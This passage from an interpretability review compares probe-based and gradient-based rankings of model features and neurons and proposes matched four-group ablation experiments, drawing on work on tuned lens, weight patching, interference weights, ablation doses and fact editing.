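The next-token lists also had an advantage over Tiwari and colleagues' gradient ranking. Palit and colleagues built a new list for each prompt from the features active on it, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used one ranking for all statements, regardless of which features were active on each. A feature on a prompt's own list is much more likely to matter for that prompt than one on a shared ranking.

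The behaviours differ too. "True" or "False" answers a question about the property the truth probe detects, but the next token after a toxic sentence may have little to do with toxicity. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model might then predict a neutral word such as "removed", and features that only help a probe detect toxicity need not affect that prediction. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether the features matter for toxic behaviour.

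The exact percentages are also uncertain. Palit and colleagues report using 50 prompts for each property, but rates such as 25% and 67% are impossible with 50 prompts. They counted any change in the most likely token, without checking whether the new token made sense. The Llama truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so its shared set is a poor test of agreement.

The effects on the probe's score suggest that some shared features contribute to both that score and the output. In Gemma, removing the shared set lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 36.5, about as much as removing the probe-only set did, while removing the next-token set hardly changed it. In Llama, however, removing the shared set raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67.

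### Neurons chosen by their output weights

Shilov and colleagues came closest to a comparison involving model weights when they checked their attribution score. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help with addition. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find directions that affect the model's arithmetic, then selected neurons whose output weights aligned with those directions. Shilov and colleagues ranked the same layer's neurons by activation times gradient and counted how many of the 28 were in the top 40.

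| Type of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

Each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, so a random 40 would be expected to include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons.

This agreement is far higher than the roughly 12% that Tiwari and colleagues found between their probe and gradient rankings of SAE features. One likely reason is that Distributed Alignment Search, unlike a probe trained only on labels, selects directions for their effect on the output. The comparison supports using gradients to find neurons that write along a direction already known to matter, but it doesn't test whether neurons on both lists affect arithmetic more than neurons on only one.

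As in Ye's sorting models, removing components one at a time could give a misleading answer to that question. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons that helps the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are important on many prompts, and then removed members of the group. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions do not change. It was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and rose to 4.56 when all six were removed. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though one of them could produce most of the group's effect alone.

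### Probes trained on the model's own predictions

In an earlier experiment, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether the directions that affect a probe's output also affect the model's, by intervening on both. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's final output. The probe, called the tuned lens, applies a learned linear transformation to h, adds a constant, then uses the model's final normalisation and output matrix to predict the next token.

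They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's predictions most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced each activation's coordinate along it with the average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream and let the later layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

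The agreement is much closer than Tiwari and colleagues found for SAE features. Some of that difference is expected, because the tuned lens is trained on the model's output, whereas their truth probe was trained on whether each statement was true.

Variance may also explain some of the correlation. If activations hardly vary along a direction, replacing them with their average barely affects either the lens or the model. Directions with more variance can have larger effects on both, even if the lens and the model use them differently. Comparing directions with similar variance would show how much of the correlation remains.

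Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the model responded in the same way to the same changes in activations. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten directions that mattered most to the lens and replaced the activations' coordinates along them with those from another text. They then compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes were more similar in later layers, where fewer steps remain between the lens and the output, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to h without a learned transformation.

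## Which interventions can confirm the result?

To separate the effect of agreement from differences in size and activity, an experiment on a model's weights could compare four matched groups of neurons: those ranked near the top by both the probe and the gradient, by only the probe, by only the gradient, and by neither.

### Comparing four groups

Suppose researchers rank the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector v and a truth probe's direction w, and again by gradient times weight for the margin between "True" and "False". The top 1% of each list contains 4,588 neurons. Two unrelated lists would share about 46, and lists with the 12% overlap that Tiwari and colleagues found for SAE features would share about 550, so there should be enough shared neurons to test.

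For each group, the researchers would then set the neurons' output vectors to zero, measure the effects and restore the weights. Each shared neuron needs a counterpart in every other group, from the same layer and with a similar output-vector length and average activation. Otherwise the shared group might have a larger effect only because its neurons write more to the residual stream. The scores need matching too, because if the two rankings are correlated, shared neurons will tend to have higher gradient scores than gradient-only neurons, and the gradient alone could explain a difference between those groups.

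The researchers would rank the neurons on one dataset and test the effect of removing them on another, ideally with different topics and wording. They would measure the truth margin, the probe's score, and unrelated behaviours such as grammar and the prediction of ordinary text. They would also refit the probe after removing the neurons. If the original probe fails but the refitted one works, the information is still present along a different direction.

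The table gives three invented sets of results for the average fall in the truth margin.

| Group removed | Scores add up | Agreement adds information | Probe adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probe only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The effect of agreement itself is the interaction:

both − probe only − gradient only + neither.

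The interaction is 0 when the scores add up, because the shared group's effect of 1.4 is what one would predict from the separate effects. The probe is useful in that case, but adding the two scores would work as well as requiring agreement. When agreement adds information, the shared group's effect is 2.5, so the interaction is 1.1. This conclusion depends on the scale, because if the effects multiplied, the prediction for the shared group would be 0.5 × 1.0 / 0.1 = 5, and 2.5 would fall short of it. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the results.

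When a gradient score is accurate, as gradient times weight is where the margin is linear, the probe can add little to predictions of the margin. It could still help identify neurons with more specific effects. Suppose removing either the shared group or the gradient-only group lowers the truth margin by 1.0, but removing the shared group damages ordinary text prediction only a fifth as much. The weights in the shared group are then more specific to truth.

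A narrower edit would test whether the neurons act through the information that the probe detects. With the probe direction w scaled to length 1, researchers can replace a neuron's output vector v with v − (w · v)w, which removes only the part along w. In the earlier four-neuron example, removing all of neuron 3's output vector lowers the margin by 0.96, and this edit lowers it by 0.48, so half the effect comes through the probe direction. As a control, researchers could remove an equally long part along a random direction.

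Adding prompts does not make up for testing too few neurons. Removing one set of 46 neurons gives one result for that set, however many prompts the researchers use. Drawing many smaller sets from each group would show how much the effect varies between sets. Because neurons can be redundant, it would also help to compare removing them individually with removing them together.

### Changing weights and changing activations

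Removing a neuron by editing weights can be identical to removing it by editing activations, since setting v to zero has the same effect as zeroing the activation at every token of every prompt. Replacing the activation with its average, ā, is equivalent to setting v to zero and adding the constant āv to the layer's output. Activation edits are more flexible, since researchers can also apply them to a single token or prompt.

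The two kinds of edit differ more when researchers copy values from another model. Suppose M = 10·k·m·x, where x is 1 if the prompt contains an instruction, k is a weight in an early neuron, and m is a weight in a later neuron that passes the signal on. In the base model k is 0 and m is 1, and training changes k to 1. When x is 1, copying the later neuron's activation from the trained model into the base model raises M from 0 to 10, because that activation includes the effect of training the earlier neuron. Copying the later neuron's weight changes nothing, because m is the same in both models.

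A weight edit also has different effects on different inputs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this for the matrix that writes a layer's attention outputs, o, into the residual stream. If p and q are vectors, adding qpᵀ to this matrix adds (p · o)q to the residual stream. The change is always along q, but its strength depends on o, and the edit has no direct effect on a token for which p · o is zero.

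### Swapping weights between related models

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this difference to separate components that hold a capability from components that pass it on. They copy one component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and keep the prompt the same. They copy both input vectors and the output vector for a neuron, and the query and output matrices for an attention head.

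Sun and colleagues first find an instruction direction by averaging the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without an instruction. They then measure the gap between the two models in similarity to this direction. A component's score is the share of that gap that closes when only its weights are swapped. Because the direction is a difference between class averages, a high score shows that the weights help form a representation. The researchers separately check whether the models follow the instructions.

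Their most detailed results are for Llama-3.2-3B with an instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations gave the highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers. Removing a few of these heads from the tuned model severely harmed its performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Copying weights instead favoured neurons in early layers. Removing these neurons also had large effects, and restoring them recovered much more performance. This fits the idea that the early neurons hold much of what training added and the heads pass it on.

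Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the 20 highest-scoring heads. The overlap between these neurons and the ones that weight patching identified averaged 0.35 across six tasks. Part of this overlap is automatic, because both calculations use the difference between the tuned and base weights, so a neuron that training hardly changed will score near zero in both.

Testing every neuron by swapping its weights is slow, so they also used a gradient estimate, which multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and adds up the results. This provides a rare direct check of a gradient ranking against interventions on parameters:

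| Model | Share of the exact top 1,000 neurons also in the gradient's top 1,000 | Time for exact method | Time for gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

On the largest model, the gradient missed about half of the neurons that the exact method ranked highest. A gradient-only or shared group would therefore leave out many weights that matter.

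Rankings based only on the weights of one input vector matched the full neuron ranking much better than rankings based only on the output vector. Researchers who compare a probe only with output vectors might therefore miss the weights where training had most of its effect.

Weight patching can find only weights that differ between two models. If a weight is essential to a capability but training left it unchanged, swapping it has no effect, so it scores zero. Sun and colleagues also limited their study to six instructions for which they could find a reliable direction.

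### Large connections that do not help

A weight can look important because it strongly connects two components, even though the connection is useless. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study this in a one-layer transformer trained at Anthropic. They calculate "virtual weights", the direct effects of one component on another through the residual stream. Each is a product of the model's weight matrices, much as a probe's score w · v is a product of a probe direction and an output vector.

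The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. Strengthening a useful connection therefore also changes others. If the resulting connections are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, Turner and colleagues call them interference weights.

The main example is the token "IN" near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

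To detect such cases, Turner and colleagues measure two properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If c lists the amounts by which the weight raises each candidate token's score, its effectiveness is

½ × average over the data of the variance of c,

where the variance weights each candidate by its probability. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. Suppose a weight raises one token's score by 1 and leaves the rest alone. If that token has a probability of 0.3, the effectiveness is 0.105. If the probability is 0.0001, it is about 0.00005, or 2,100 times smaller. A large connection can thus have almost no effect if it promotes tokens that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

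A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove that weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. Researchers needed up to a billion tokens to measure the sign reliably, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. A test on a few hundred true and false statements can show what a weight does on those statements, but not whether it is useful to the model in general.

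The most effective weights in the sample were overwhelmingly helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did more damage at every level of pruning.

These results don't translate directly into parameter edits, because the 2.9 million parameters produce about 331 million virtual weights, and changing a parameter to remove one virtual weight affects others. But the "utions" connection shows why a large w · v may arise accidentally from crowding, and why researchers running the four-group experiment need to measure whether an effect helps as well as its size.

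### What ablation removes

Setting an activation to zero does not necessarily remove the information in it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe each ablation as a point on a scale, λ. They pair true and false statements that are otherwise identical, and write m for the midpoint between a neuron's two activations. If the neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to a value s gives a dose of

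λ = 2(m − s) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of λ = 2 × 3 / (−2) = −3, which reverses the difference and triples it. The same edit on the false statement gives a dose of +3, which triples the difference without reversing it. If the activations were 4 and 3.8, the doses would be −39 and +39. Zero-ablation can therefore push a neuron far outside its natural range and have opposite effects on the two kinds of statement.

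Replacing the activation with its average is safer. In the example with activations of 4 and 2, the average is 3 and the dose is zero for both statements. But Ahmad and colleagues note that this is neutral only on average across pairs. A pair whose midpoint differs from the overall average can still get a large dose, especially if its two activations are close together.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how four models from different families judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons, which they first noticed because the neurons' activations sharply separated true statements from false ones. Replacing these activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total preference for the right answers. Here, a property that a probe could detect led researchers to neurons with large causal effects.

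They then changed the core's activation by different doses and measured how much later neurons and other weight-based directions contributed to the answer. The contributions of 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these 68, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the core in the normal model. One counterweight in Gemma went from lowering the right answers' margins by 2.1 to raising them by 3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed.

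A counterweight can also explain results that look like compensation by backup components. Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the margin, and a counterweight driven by its signal subtracts 2. Removing the core neuron lowers the margin from 3 to 0, a fall of 3 rather than 5, because the counterweight's effect disappears too, even though no backup has switched on. The ablation correctly measures the core neuron's total effect but understates its direct contribution.

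Counterweights could also hide effects in the shared group. Many of those that Ahmad and colleagues studied write along truth-related directions, so they could rank highly on both lists and cancel the effect of removing core neurons. Researchers should therefore separate neurons that raise the margin from those that lower it, and try several edits within the range of natural activations. The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress truth-related words.

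### Locating a fact and editing it

A successful edit at one location in a model is weak evidence that the location is the right one, though researchers often use this test. Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a prompt, restores the original activations in certain layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used an editing method, ROME, to change one layer's MLP weights so that the model gave a false answer.

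The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edit's success. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%. Tracing added so little partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But with other editing methods and goals, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so an edit in one layer can override information from another.

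Researchers could use regression to predict each neuron's effect from its layer, size, activation and gradient score, then add its probe score and the product of the probe and gradient scores. If the product improves predictions for neurons left out of the fitting, agreement provides information beyond the separate scores.

Later work found that location can affect how well an edit lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) edited facts about athletes and their sports in three models. It used probes to find the layers where an athlete's sport rapidly became easier to decode, and trained only the MLP weights in those layers. These edits held up better than edits to the same number of parameters at locations chosen by causal tracing or gradient-based attribution patching, both on multiple-choice questions and after retraining on half of the original facts. However, the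 comparison involved large components and did not include a group chosen by both probes and gradients.

Wang and Veitch give a stronger reason not to treat a successful edit as confirmation. They used probes to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding the difference between class averages at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than the same kind of edit at random heads, which appeared to confirm that the selected heads were special.

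The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to make the answers as truthful as possible. Edits at 16 random heads were then often as good as edits at the selected heads, and about as good as training the output matrices of all the heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five worked as well as training all the output matrices, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

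Like steering, an optimised edit shows only that researchers can control the model's behaviour. The four-group experiment should therefore use removal or fixed changes of equal size. If researchers train edits instead, every group needs the same training and number of adjustable parameters.

### Requiring several tests

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes accepting a circuit only if it passes tests of necessity, sufficiency and invariance. Removing the circuit must harm the behaviour by at least a set amount. Copying its activations from an input with a different meaning must change the output in the predicted direction. Both effects must hold across inputs that express the same meaning in different languages or styles.

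A German and a Spanish sentence about the same woman would count as having the same meaning for a circuit that handles gender when translating into French. Copying the circuit's activations between them should hardly change the French output, but copying from a sentence about a man should change it. Because activations may differ between languages, Long allows a learned mapping between them. Copying activations from components that only identify the language should have little effect.

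The overall score is the share of sampled interventions that have the predicted result, and it must exceed a cut-off in every language. Researchers would set the cut-off high enough that few "placebo" circuits pass. Some placebos would be random, and others would be chosen to predict an irrelevant property. Researchers would also fix the thresholds in advance and keep the search for circuits separate from the tests. Long proposes this protocol but reports no experimental results.

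Combining the tests into one score can hide a failure. Suppose 40% of the interventions test necessity, 40% test sufficiency and 20% test whether the result is stable across languages. A circuit that passes every necessity and sufficiency test but fails every stability test would score 0.8, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.75. Reporting a separate score for each kind of test would avoid this.

Long notes that several circuits may pass if their effects are redundant, so passing does not show that a circuit is the only one responsible. But redundancy could also make each circuit fail the necessity test.

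Long's rule is a test for accepting a particular circuit, and the four-group experiment measures whether agreement is a good way to choose one. Researchers could combine them by applying the rule to many small sets of weights from each group, using the "neither" sets as placebos. If the shared sets passed more often than gradient-only sets with similar gradient scores, agreement would have helped find weights whose effects persist when the wording or language changes.
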